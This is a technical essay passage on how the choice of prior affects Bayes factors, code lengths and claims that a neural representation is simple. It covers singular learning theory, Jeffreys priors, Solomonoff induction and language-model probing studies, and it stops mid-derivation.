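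Lotfi and colleagues defend the sensitivity on similar grounds. Evidence is the probability that the prior would generate the data, so it naturally changes with the prior. They illustrate this with the orbit of Mercury, whose irregularities astronomers once tried to explain by an unseen planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law of gravity. Each of those explanations could have fit many different orbits. General relativity could fit only orbits very close to the observed one, so it has much higher evidence. Its prior is nearly as concentrated as the one that put all its probability on a coin bias of 0.8, but Einstein's theory determined where the probability went. Lotfi and colleagues do think people misuse evidence when they treat it as a forecast of how well a trained model will predict new data, which is a separate question.

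Bayesian Spectacles' blog post *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* offers a more technical defence, arguing that Bayes factors need this sensitivity to be consistent. An analyst should reach the same result whether a dataset arrives all at once or in batches. Suppose the coin's eight heads came first. With the uniform prior, they favour the unknown bias by 28.4 to 1. The posterior, which leans strongly towards heads, then becomes the prior for the last two tosses, and the two tails count against the unknown bias by 13.75 to 1. Dividing 28.4 by 13.75 gives 2.07, the same as for all ten tosses together. If the analyst had instead reused the uniform prior for the second batch, the two tails would have favoured the unknown bias by 1.33 to 1, and the combined Bayes factor would have been 38. A measure that responded to the tails in the same way under both priors could not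 give consistent results.

That argument shows that a consistent measure must respond to the prior, but not that any particular prior is a good one. *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, another post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, proposes treating rival priors as rival hypotheses. In its example, three proponents of an effect each state a prior, and the data favour the null over these priors by factors of about 7, 5 and 26. Dividing 26 by 5 shows that the most cautious proponent's prior predicted the data about five times as well as the most optimistic proponent's. The same division in Lovric's example favours the prior of width 0.8 over the prior of width 1.5 by 1.8 to 1. His two analysts tested different claims about the size of the effect, and 50 observations barely distinguish those claims.

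Whether a Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior is acceptable depends on whether the prior represents a hypothesis that someone holds. Robert accepts that a Bayes factor requires a realistic account of the alternative, and says that one may see this as a strength or a weakness. Vanpaemel's models meet the requirement because psychologists have theories about the parameters. When nobody has a view about plausible parameter values, the width of the prior doesn't represent anyone's hypothesis. The Bayes factor still correctly compares the two priors, but the analyst has no particular reason to care about the result.

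## Does more data, or a neutral prior, remove the choice?

More data makes the prior matter less, but only in relative terms: the other parts of the evidence grow while the prior's part stays the same size. The single-peak approximation used earlier for the coin shows this once it covers $d$ parameters and $n$ observations. As observations accumulate, the likelihood's peak narrows in every direction in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying the height of the peak by its volume and by the prior density there, and taking logarithms, gives

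$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{d}{2}\log n + \Big[\log p(\hat\theta \mid M) + \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\log\det J\Big].$$

The matrix $J$ measures how sharply the average log likelihood per observation curves at the best-fitting value $\hat\theta$. The first term, the fit, grows in proportion to $n$, and the second grows with $\log n$. The prior appears only in the bracketed terms, which approach constants as $n$ grows.

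A perverse prior for the coin of unknown bias might put 99.9 percent of its probability on chances of heads below 0.1 and spread the remaining 0.1 percent evenly from 0 to 1. After eight heads in ten tosses, this prior favours the fair coin by about 480 to 1, whereas the uniform prior favours the unknown bias by 2.1 to 1. If the coin keeps landing heads 80 percent of the time, each toss adds an average of 0.278 bits to the biased coin's advantage in fit, while the handicap from the perverse prior stays at 10 bits. By 50 tosses, the unknown bias is favoured even under the perverse prior. After 1,000, it is favoured by 263 bits under the perverse prior and 273 under the uniform one.

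Statisticians call this behaviour consistency. Llorente and colleagues separate two cases, both with the priors held fixed while the data grow without limit. If one of the candidate models contains the true distribution, that model's posterior probability goes to 1. If none does, the probability concentrates on the model closest to the truth in KL divergence, though that model may still be poor.

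Consistency doesn't establish how much data is enough, and the amount can be discouragingly large when the simpler model is true. If a coin is fair, the fair-coin model and the unknown-bias model fit about equally well in the long run, so only the $\log n$ term separates them. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a uniform prior over the bias gives odds of 25 to 1 for the fair coin, while a prior spread evenly from 0.48 to 0.52 gives 1.3 to 1. With one parameter, the penalty grows as half the logarithm of $n$, so offsetting a thousandfold higher prior density at the true value takes a million times as much data.

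The result also requires the prior to have some density at the true value. Someone who gives zero prior probability to any bias above 0.5 will never arrive at 0.8, however many times they toss the coin.

### When the constant is tens of thousands of bits

The prior term does not change with the sample size $n$, but it is a sum over parameters, so it can be large when a model has many of them. A linear probe that takes vectors of 768 numbers and chooses among 17 parts of speech has $768 \times 17 = 13{,}056$ weights. If the analyst makes the prior on every weight ten times as wide, the prior density can fall by a factor of ten for each fitted weight. This changes the prior term by 3.32 bits per weight, or about 43,000 bits in all.

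In the expansion above, this has the same effect as calculating the probe's complexity penalty for a hundred times as much data. The added code length is also about what it would take to send the labels of 10,600 words without a model. In a dataset of a million labelled words, it comes to 0.043 bits per word. A wider prior could therefore reverse a comparison with a much smaller probe whose average fit is worse by less than 0.043 bits per word, and nothing in the large-sample theory implies that a million words is too few.

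The figure of 43,000 bits is a ceiling, which the probe reaches only if the data determine every weight precisely. When the data say nothing about a weight, its posterior is the same as its prior, both widen together, and the Occam factor stays at 1. For a bell-curve prior of width $\tau$ and a weight that the data alone would measure with standard error $s$, widening the prior tenfold increases the penalty by

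$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1+100k}{1+k} \text{ bits}, \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{s^2}.$$

The increase is the full 3.3 bits if the original prior was ten times as wide as the standard error, 0.5 bits if it was a tenth as wide, and 0.007 bits if it was a hundredth as wide. A wider prior also shrinks the fitted weights less, which can improve the fit and offset part of the increase.

Some combinations of weights stay undetermined however much data there is. Adding the same vector to the weights of all 17 labels leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so 768 combinations never affect a prediction. With these excluded, widening the prior tenfold can add at most about 41,000 bits. If the input vectors vary mostly along a few directions, the data will leave many more combinations almost undetermined. If the data determined 1,000 combinations well and barely constrained the rest, the same widening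 would add around 3,300 bits.

### Models with redundant parameters

This kind of redundancy makes the expansion invalid, because the likelihood no longer has a single peak with a definite volume. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and the data carry some information about every direction in parameter space. He calls all other models singular, including neural networks, mixtures, hidden Markov models and, in general, models with hidden layers or variables.

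The smallest example is a network with two weights in sequence, $a$ and $b$, which predicts $abx$ from an input $x$. If the true output is just noise around zero, the network is right whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, so the best parameters form a cross instead of a point. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the settings with $|ab|$ below 0.01 take up 5.6 percent of the square. In a regular model with a single best point at the centre, the settings within 0.01 of that point would take up only 0.008 percent. Far more of the prior is therefore on parameters that fit well, and the Occam factor penalizes the model much less than the number of weights suggests.

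The learning coefficient $\lambda$ makes this precise. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all parameter values whose predictions come within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ of the best available. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. A regular model has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. The two-weight network has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, although $d/2$ is 1. Watanabe's version of the expansion is

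$$\log p(D \mid M) = \log p(D \mid \theta_0) - \lambda \log n + (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

with $\theta_0$ a parameter value that comes closest to the truth and $O(1)$ a remainder that doesn't grow. In one of his examples, a neural network with three parameters has $\lambda = 3/4$, half of what the parameter count would give.

The prior affects $\lambda$ only in special cases. If its density near the best parameters is positive and finite, changing the prior changes $c$ but not $\lambda$. A prior that falls to zero at the best parameters does change $\lambda$. For one weight $w$ with a true value of zero and a divergence proportional to $w^2$, any prior with positive density at zero gives $\lambda = 1/2$. A prior whose density falls off like $w^2$ near zero gives $\lambda = 3/2$, which triples the penalty. Ordinary priors affect only the constant-order remainder. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian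 Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes that the standard large-sample formulas differ from the exact log evidence by amounts of that order.

The learning coefficient also depends on the unknown true distribution, as *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) points out, so analysts have to estimate or bound it. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers two-parameter models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for small networks. For large networks, researchers use a local version, which measures volume only around the weights that training found. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that this local coefficient, unlike the prior density, stays the same under any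 smooth change of coordinates.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated it for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their estimator samples weights near the trained ones and records how far the loss rises on average. They compared the result with a cruder measure of complexity, the smallest number of distinct values to which the weights can be rounded without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over a long stretch of training, the two measures rose together almost linearly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, though the fit leaves out some checkpoints. This is good evidence that the estimates track something real about how far a network can be compressed.

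The estimates still depend on choices. Urdshals and colleagues report that they are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. One setting controls how strongly the sampler pulls the weights back towards the trained ones. In the formula, this pull has the same form as a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights. *Exact Algebraic Computation* adds that there is no known guarantee that such samplers converge.

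Urdshals and colleagues also prove that there is a two-part code whose excess length grows as $\lambda \log n$. The code assigns a short codeword to any distribution that occupies a large volume of weight space. They describe this as following the model's implicit bias. It amounts to a uniform prior over the weights, and whether that prior counts as neutral depends on the coordinates used for the weights.

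### A uniform prior depends on the coordinates

Describe the coin by $\phi = \theta^2$, its chance of landing heads twice in a row. This carries the same information as the chance of heads $\theta$, and every coin has exactly one value of each. But a prior that is uniform over $\phi$ has density $2\theta$ over $\theta$, so it leans towards heads. In general a density picks up a factor when the coordinates change,

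$$p(\phi) = p(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right| ,$$

and a constant density stays constant only if that factor is constant.

For the eight heads and two tails, a prior uniform over the chance of getting two heads in two tosses favours the unknown bias by 3.1 to 1. A prior uniform over the chance of getting two tails in two tosses favours it by 1.03 to 1. Statisticians often work with the log odds of heads, but a uniform prior over log odds can't be proper because log odds run from minus infinity to infinity.

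A finite list of hypotheses avoids this problem, since new coordinates only rename the items, but equal weights still depend on how the hypotheses are divided. For a coin, "fair" gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is "biased", but one third if "biased" is split into "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails".

### Jeffreys priors and the normalised maximum likelihood code

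Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same answer in every coordinate system. It sets the density in proportion to

$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{\det I(\theta)} ,$$

where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log likelihood. Fisher information is high where a small change in the parameter makes a noticeable difference to the data. When the coordinates change, its square root picks up the same factor as a density does, so two analysts who apply the rule in different coordinates end up with the same prior. Roughly speaking, the prior is uniform over distinguishable distributions. For the coin it is $1/\big(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}\big)$, which puts extra weight near 0 and 1, where small changes in bias are easiest to detect.

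The normalised maximum likelihood code reaches a similar place without naming a prior. It starts from the best-fit likelihood, which can't serve as a code because its values over all possible datasets add up to more than 1. Dividing by that sum repairs it:

$$p_{\text{NML}}(D) = \frac{p(D \mid \hat\theta(D))}{\sum_{D'} p(D' \mid \hat\theta(D'))} .$$

Every dataset then costs the same number of bits more than its own best fit, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. For ten coin tosses the sum is 4.66, so the excess is 2.22 bits. Here are all the candidates for neutrality on the same ten tosses:

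| Rule | Bits for the ten tosses | Odds for the unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the chance of two heads | 8.37 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Uniform over the chance of heads | 8.95 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Jeffreys prior | 9.26 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 9.44 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Uniform over the chance of two tails | 9.95 | 1.03 to 1 |

Jeffreys and his successors would defend the Jeffreys prior and normalised maximum likelihood, neither of which requires an opinion about which coin biases are common. The two rules give similar code lengths, which converge in regular models as the data grow.

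Both still need a parameter range. Llorente and colleagues warn that Jeffreys priors are often improper. For the displacement of the bead in the earlier example, the Fisher information is the same everywhere, so Jeffreys's rule gives a uniform density over the whole real line, which leaves the Bayes factor undefined. The normalised code fails there too, because its sum becomes an integral that is infinite. If the analyst restricts the displacement to a range of length $m$, the integral is $m/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, where $s$ is the standard error. For an estimate inside that range, the odds for no movement then equal those from Jeffreys's 1939 formula with a uniform prior of length $m$, although the code has no explicit prior.

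The Jeffreys prior and the normalised code also depend on the sample space, the set of datasets that could have occurred. Suppose the tenth toss was the second tail. One experimenter had planned to toss ten times, and another had planned to stop at the second tail. Both have the same sequence and the same likelihood. But Fisher information averages over the data that might have appeared, and under the second plan the Jeffreys density becomes proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1}$, whose integral is infinite. The sum in the normalised code also diverges. A Bayesian with a fixed prior would ignore the stopping plan, but under these rules the odds are about 1.6 to 1 for the first plan and undefined for the second.

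Neural models add further difficulties. In the two-weight network, the determinant of the Fisher information is zero everywhere because only the product $ab$ can be estimated from the data. The same is true of the linear softmax probe, unless the analyst removes the redundancy by fixing one label's weights. The normalised code still works with redundant weights, but its sum runs over every possible labelling of the words, and each labelling requires training a probe. The code is also uninformative when there are 768 or fewer words and their vectors are linearly independent, because the 17-label probe can then fit any labelling arbitrarily closely. Every term in the sum is then 1, and the code is no shorter than sending the labels without a model.

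### The shortest program, on which machine?

A more ambitious proposal measures simplicity without any statistical model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\} .$$

$U$ is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas printing a thousand random digits requires a program that contains the digits. If no program is the beginning of another, the program lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality, so $2^{-K_U(x)}$ works as a prior over all strings.

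The case for calling this prior objective rests on the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c .$$

The proof uses an interpreter that lets $U$ run programs written for $V$, and $c$ is the interpreter's length. Because $c$ doesn't depend on $x$, the choice of machine makes a small relative difference for long and complicated strings.

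The theorem puts no limit on $c$ across machines. For example, we can build the one-bit codeword of the previous section into the hardware by modifying an ordinary machine $U$ to favour one string of a billion random bits. The modified machine $V$ prints this string when its program is 0. If the program starts with 1, $V$ runs the rest of it on $U$. The invariance theorem holds for $U$ and $V$, but the constant is about a billion because an interpreter for $V$ on $U$ has to contain the string.

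Admitting only machines that have a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine would exclude $V$, but Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. They also describe an attempt to avoid choosing a reference machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another. The attempt failed because no stable set of weights exists.

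The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the underlying point in 1955, that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on which words a language treats as basic. Call an emerald "grue" if it has already been observed and is green, or if it has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue. The green hypothesis seems simpler in English because the definition of grue needs a clause about observation. In a language whose basic words are grue and "bleen", which means blue if already observed and green if not, a speaker has to define green as grue if observed and bleen if not, so the definition of green needs the extra clause instead.

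*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) makes the same point about programs. In Python, printing zeros forever takes a shorter program than printing ten zeros and then ones forever. On a machine with different basic instructions, the second program can be shorter, and a prior based on that machine then makes a one more probable than a zero after ten zeros. Similarly, what counts as a uniform prior for the coin depends on whether the basic quantity is the chance of heads or the chance of two heads.

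### Do all the machines agree in the end?

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction weights each possible beginning of a sequence by the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all the minimal programs that produce it. It then predicts the next bit from the ratio of weights. Each universal machine has its own Solomonoff prior, and Neth examines two standard replies to the objections against these priors.

The first reply is that the priors converge as data accumulate. By the invariance theorem, any two Solomonoff priors stay within a constant factor of each other, so they give probability zero to exactly the same events. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that their largest disagreement about the future almost surely shrinks to zero as the observed sequence grows. Leike and Hutter also note that, for a sequence that some program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most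 a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to this bound. For the machine with the built-in favourite, that constant is on the order of a billion errors.

Defenders' second reply is that one can approximate a Solomonoff prior, for example by stopping the search for the shortest program after a fixed time. This addresses a different objection, that nobody can compute the prior because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every string.

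Neth's dilemma is that these two replies undermine each other. He uses an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior, we can build a sequence by working out at each step which bit has the higher probability under the prior and writing down the other one. The sequence is computable because the prior is, but the prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it must give the whole sequence probability zero. Every computable approximation therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between approximations. For instance, the prior that treats all bits as fair coin tosses gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros, while another computable prior might give that run probability one. When two priors differ on what has probability zero, the convergence theorem no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart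 showed that at least one of the priors must then give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

So the only Solomonoff priors proven to converge are ones nobody can use. Neth claims that the usable ones lose this guarantee, not that they fail to converge. An analyst could restore the guarantee by admitting only approximations that rule out the same patterns, but this would exclude some computable patterns in advance. That exclusion defeats a universal theory of induction. It is much easier to accept for an analyst comparing a handful of probes, who never hoped to detect every computable pattern. But that analyst is then choosing a prior on substantive grounds and can no longer claim that it is neutral.

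Defenders of Solomonoff's approach concede that for any continuation of a short sequence, some machine predicts it. Another remedy they propose is to put background knowledge, in the extreme case all of recorded science, before the data and predict how the combined string continues. That string is long even when the new data are few, so the choice of machine has less influence. Alternatively, the background knowledge can be supplied as an input that does not count toward the complexity of each hypothesis.

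This helps when someone picked the machine without thinking, and it matches how scientists judge emeralds, since centuries of experience with coloured stones count against grue. It helps less when the person who built the machine already knew the combined string. The analyst also has to decide what counts as background knowledge and how to encode it in bits. The proposal is still an improvement, because it replaces a prior about which little can be said with one that other people can inspect and dispute, but it does not remove the choice.

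These replies all assume that the prior doesn't affect which data arrive. Leike and Hutter study a case where it does. Their subject is AIXI, a theoretical agent that holds a universal prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They pick an arbitrary computable course of action and put most of the prior's weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to that course, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An agent that keeps to the course never sees anything to distinguish this environment from an ordinary one, so its belief that departing would end all reward never weakens. With rewards between 0 and 1, the prior can make the agent stay on the course for as long as it expects more than, say, 0.01 from doing so, even if another action would bring close to 1.

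This prior is universal in the technical sense, because it gives every computable environment some probability. The demand for short interpreters doesn't clearly exclude it. In the example with 0.01, Leike and Hutter's bound on the length of the interpreter for running the ordinary machine on the rigged one is 7 bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of the chosen course of action, which is short if that course is "do nothing".

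## How does the prior affect a claim that a representation is simple?

A probe's accuracy at labeling parts of speech isn't enough to show that a network stores them in a simple form. Pimentel and colleagues argue that, under a weak assumption, the vectors a language model computes from a sentence carry exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe with enough training data would therefore do equally well on almost any model's vectors, and we would learn about the language from its accuracy, but nothing about the model.

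Probes can label words almost as accurately from a largely random network as from a trained one. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word embeddings, the vectors that ELMo gives to words before it considers their context, but had random matrices in place of every weight above them. Using vectors from the next layer up, probes labelled parts of speech with 97.8 percent accuracy for the trained network and 95.7 percent for the random one. For the names of people, places and other entities, the figures were 95.0 and 93.5 percent. The trained embeddings help the random copy, and the word alone is usually enough to predict the label. Pimentel and colleagues reached 86 percent on English parts of speech without a network, by looking up each word's most frequent label in the training data.

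Accuracy can also rank two tasks in the wrong order. In a control task, the researcher gives each distinct word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. On ELMo's embedding layer, Voita and Titov's probe reached 96.3 percent on random labels and 93.7 percent on real parts of speech. The higher score doesn't mean that ELMo encodes the random labels better, because the probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, more than enough to memorise a vocabulary. The analyst therefore needs a way to penalise the probe for using that capacity.

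### ELMo's code lengths under one prior

Voita and Titov used the variational code, which adds the bits needed to send the probe's weights under a prior to the bits needed to send the labels:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random labels (percent) | Code length, real / random labels (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

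Sending the labels without a model would take 5.2 million bits. The random labels have a longer code than the real labels on every layer, including layer 0, where accuracy is higher for the random labels. On layer 0, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real labels, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov report that these results are stable and conclude that description length, unlike accuracy, requires no search for the right probe settings. They tested ten settings on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while the variational code was shorter for the real labels in all ten, at 159,000 to 163,000 bits against 254,000 to 336,000. But the settings only combine one or two hidden layers with five layer widths from 50 to 1,000 units, and none of them changes the prior. Every variational probe uses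 the neuron-removing priors of Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*. Training can therefore discard surplus neurons, so it isn't very surprising that the starting width makes little difference. Voita (2020), in a blog post about the paper, treats the prior as a choice: "You can choose priors for weights to get something interesting."

The comparison between real and random labels would probably hold under another reasonable prior, because random labels can't be compressed much. Suppose a text has $V$ distinct words and the random labels come from a distribution with $H$ bits of entropy. Any code that the sender and receiver agree on before the labels are drawn needs at least $VH$ bits on average. With 40,000 distinct words and 4 bits of entropy, that minimum is 160,000 bits under every prior. A prior could make the random labels look simple only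 if someone built it after seeing them. Another prior could still lengthen the code for the real labels, but the short code already found for them shows that they have a regularity the random ones lack.

Comparisons between representations have no such floor, because the labels are the same on both sides and only the vectors differ. For parts of speech, Voita and Titov's variational code is 209,000 bits for layer 1 of the trained ELMo and 273,000 for the random copy. The trained network has the shorter code, as expected, but the gap is no more dramatic than the one in error rates (2.2 and 4.3 percent). On layer 2, when the task is to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code is slightly longer for the trained network, at 56,800 bits against 54,300 for the random one. An online code, which has no stated prior over weights, gives 55,000 for the trained network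 and 65,000 for the random one. Which network appears to represent the property more simply therefore depends on the code. The sparsity prior could be responsible, or the variational method may have found a poor approximation to the posterior, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### A penalty on the weights is a log prior

Pimentel and colleagues make their case with linear probes, where everything is explicit. They train the weight matrix $W$ to minimise

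$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid h_i, W) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_* .$$

The first term measures how badly the probe predicts the labels $t_i$ from the vectors $h_i$. The second is a penalty whose strength $\lambda$ the analyst sets. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along different directions. The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is their sum. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, which is the number of directions the probe uses. Researchers often use the nuclear norm in place of the rank because it is easier to minimise.

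Reversing the sign and exponentiating turns the sum into a product:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid h_i, W) \times e^{-\lambda \lVert W \rVert_*} .$$

This is a likelihood multiplied by a prior, apart from a constant. The probe with the lowest penalised loss is therefore the most probable probe under a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda \lVert W \rVert_*}$. The same holds for any penalty $c(W)$ for which $e^{-c(W)}$ has a finite integral. If two probes fit the labels equally well, their ranking depends only on $c$. An analyst can therefore make any matrix $W_0$ the simplest by penalising $\lVert W - W_0 \rVert_*$ instead, much as they could favour any hypothesis by giving it a one-bit codeword. Pimentel and colleagues call this dependence on the prior "a fundamental problem" that will remain however one extends the method, though they don't accuse anyone of exploiting it.

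Pimentel and colleagues make a slip that shows how easily one prior can be mistaken for another. When they connect the penalty to description length, they square the nuclear norm and state that the resulting prior is a Gaussian distribution over matrices. A Gaussian prior with equal, independent spread for each weight penalises the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared weights and equals the sum of the squared singular values, $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots$. The squared nuclear norm is $(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots)^2$, and the two are equal only if at most one singular value is above zero. Both published versions of the paper contain the equation.

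Two small matrices are enough to show the difference:

| Weight matrix | Squared nuclear norm | Squared Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| diag(1.5, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The first matrix uses two directions moderately, and the second uses one direction more strongly. With $\lambda = 1$, the squared-nuclear-norm prior gives the second matrix 2.4 times the density of the first, while the Gaussian gives the first 1.13 times the density of the second. With 17 labels, two probes with the same Frobenius norm can have squared nuclear norms that differ by a factor of 17. The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which penalise the nuclear norm itself, but it would mislead someone who used a Gaussian prior believing it favours low-rank probes.

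### When the simplest probe reads only the word

Those experiments compare BERT and similar models, which compute a vector for each word in its context, with representations that ignore context, including fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, and a one-hot code, which identifies the word but carries no information about its meaning. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and the one-hot code together outperformed BERT at labelling parts of speech at every value of the nuclear norm. In English, the one-hot code worked best with the simplest probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, worked best with the more complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that an analyst who looked only for simplicity would have to choose the one-hot code. Their explanation is that a very simple probe can't use much beyond the word's identity, which a one-hot code provides directly.

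That explanation is plausible, but the one-hot code's success also depends partly on which parameters the prior covers. Pimentel and colleagues froze the other representations but trained the one-hot word vectors together with the probe. Their penalty, as written, applies only to $W$. Since $Wh = (W/10)(10h)$, training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights and enlarging the word vectors, without changing any predictions. BERT's frozen vectors can't grow in this way. A description length that included the word table would make the one-hot code look less simple, since assigning one of 17 labels to each of 17,000 words takes about 69,000 bits if all labels are equally likely.

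Plotting accuracy against the nuclear norm has a further problem. Dividing every weight in a linear probe by 1,000 shrinks the norm by the same factor but leaves the top-ranked label for each word unchanged. Any accuracy a linear probe can reach is therefore possible with a nuclear norm arbitrarily close to zero, and the published curves show which probes training found at each penalty strength. Code length avoids this problem because shrinking the weights makes the predicted probabilities more uniform, which lengthens the code for the labels.

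The choice of complexity measure also changes some of the paper's rankings. Pimentel and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, after capping the nuclear norm at 400 and rescaling. For Finnish parts of speech, fastText beats BERT by 0.90 to 0.86 under the nuclear norm but loses by 0.78 to 0.80 under rank. For grammatical relations in English, BERT leads its relative RoBERTa by 0.87 to 0.79 under the nuclear norm, and the two tie at 0.85 under rank. These differences are modest. One possible cause of the changes in ranking is that the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the vectors and rank doesn't.

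### The same information at a tenth of the scale

The scale of a representation can decide a comparison even when no one is trying to favour either side. Suppose representation A gives each word a single number, and representation B gives the same number divided by 10, so both hold the same information. To measure how simply each one encodes a numerical property $y$, an analyst uses a linear probe with one weight, $y = wh + \text{noise}$, where $h$ is the number the representation gives the word and the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation $s$.

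For such a probe the likelihood of the data is an exact bell curve in $w$:

$$\ell(w) = \ell_{\max} \exp\!\left(-\frac{P (w-\hat w)^2}{2}\right), \qquad P = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i h_i^2 .$$

The best-fitting weight is $\hat w$, and the precision $P$ measures how tightly the data determine it. Dividing every $h$ by 10 multiplies the best weight by 10 and divides the precision by 100, so if A has $\hat w = 2$ and $P = 100$, B has $\hat w = 20$ and $P = 1$. The products $\hat w h$, the best predictions and $\ell_{\max}$ don't change.

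Now give the weight a Gaussian prior centred on zero with width $\tau$. The evidence is

$$p(D) = \frac{\ell_{\max}}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}} \int \exp\!\left(-\frac{w^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{P(w-\hat w)^2}{2}\right) dw .$$

Completing the square in the exponent separates a part that depends on $w$ from a constant, $-P\hat w^2 / \big(2(1+P\tau^2)\big)$. The part that depends on $w$ is another bell curve, whose area is $\sqrt{2\pi\tau^2/(1+P\tau^2)}$. Multiplying everything together and taking logarithms gives

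$$\ln p(D) = \ln \ell_{\max} - \underbrace{\left[\frac12 \ln(1+P\tau^2) + \frac{P\hat w^2}{2(1+P\tau^2)}\right]}_{\text{penalty}} .$$

The first term of the penalty grows as the prior widens relative to what the data allow. The second is large when the best weight lies far out in the prior's tail. Using natural logarithms expresses the penalty in nats, each worth 1.44 bits:

| Prior width $\tau$ | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Preferred representation |
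|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 100.3 | A, by 96 nats |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 | B, by 0.3 nats |
| 100 | 6.9 | 4.6 | B, by 2.3 nats |

With a width of 1, the weight of 20 that B requires is 20 standard deviations from the centre of the prior, so B appears extremely complex. With a width of 100, neither weight is unusual under the prior, and B has the smaller penalty because its data determine the weight less precisely and so rule out a smaller share of the prior. The preference switches from A to B at a width of about 9.2. As the prior widens further, B's advantage approaches $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. This is 3.3 bits for each well-determined weight, the same as the penalty found earlier for making the prior ten times as wide.

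The gap arises because the analyst used the same prior on the weights of both representations. That choice looks fair, but a weight of 2 on A means the same thing as a weight of 20 on B. Giving A a prior of width $\tau$ and B a prior of width $10\tau$ removes the gap. The penalty depends only on $P$ times the squared prior width and on $P\hat w^2$. The first is $100\tau^2$ for both representations and the second is 400, so A and B receive equal evidence at every $\tau$.

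Dividing each representation by its typical size before training the probe has the same effect. For vectors with many coordinates, the analyst must decide what counts as typical size. The analyst could rescale all the coordinates by a common factor, rescale each separately, or also remove the correlations between them (whitening). After whitening, any two representations related by an invertible linear transformation get the same score under a Gaussian prior. This protects the result from arbitrary differences in scale, but a property that barely affects the vectors then counts as just as simple to read off as one that dominates them.

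### Which representations each kind of prior favours

A Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squared weights. It favours representations in which the labels differ along directions where the vectors vary a lot, because small weights are then enough to separate the labels. A prior based on the nuclear norm similarly favours large variation, but also favours representations in which a few directions separate all the labels. Neither prior depends on how those directions line up with the individual coordinates.

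Sparse priors do depend on it. *Fast Conditional Network Compression Using Bayesian HyperNetworks* (2022) writes out a version of the kind of prior that Louizos and colleagues used. Each weight $w_{ij}$ leading out of neuron $i$ has a Gaussian prior whose width $z_i$ is shared by all of that neuron's outgoing weights, and the width has its own prior:

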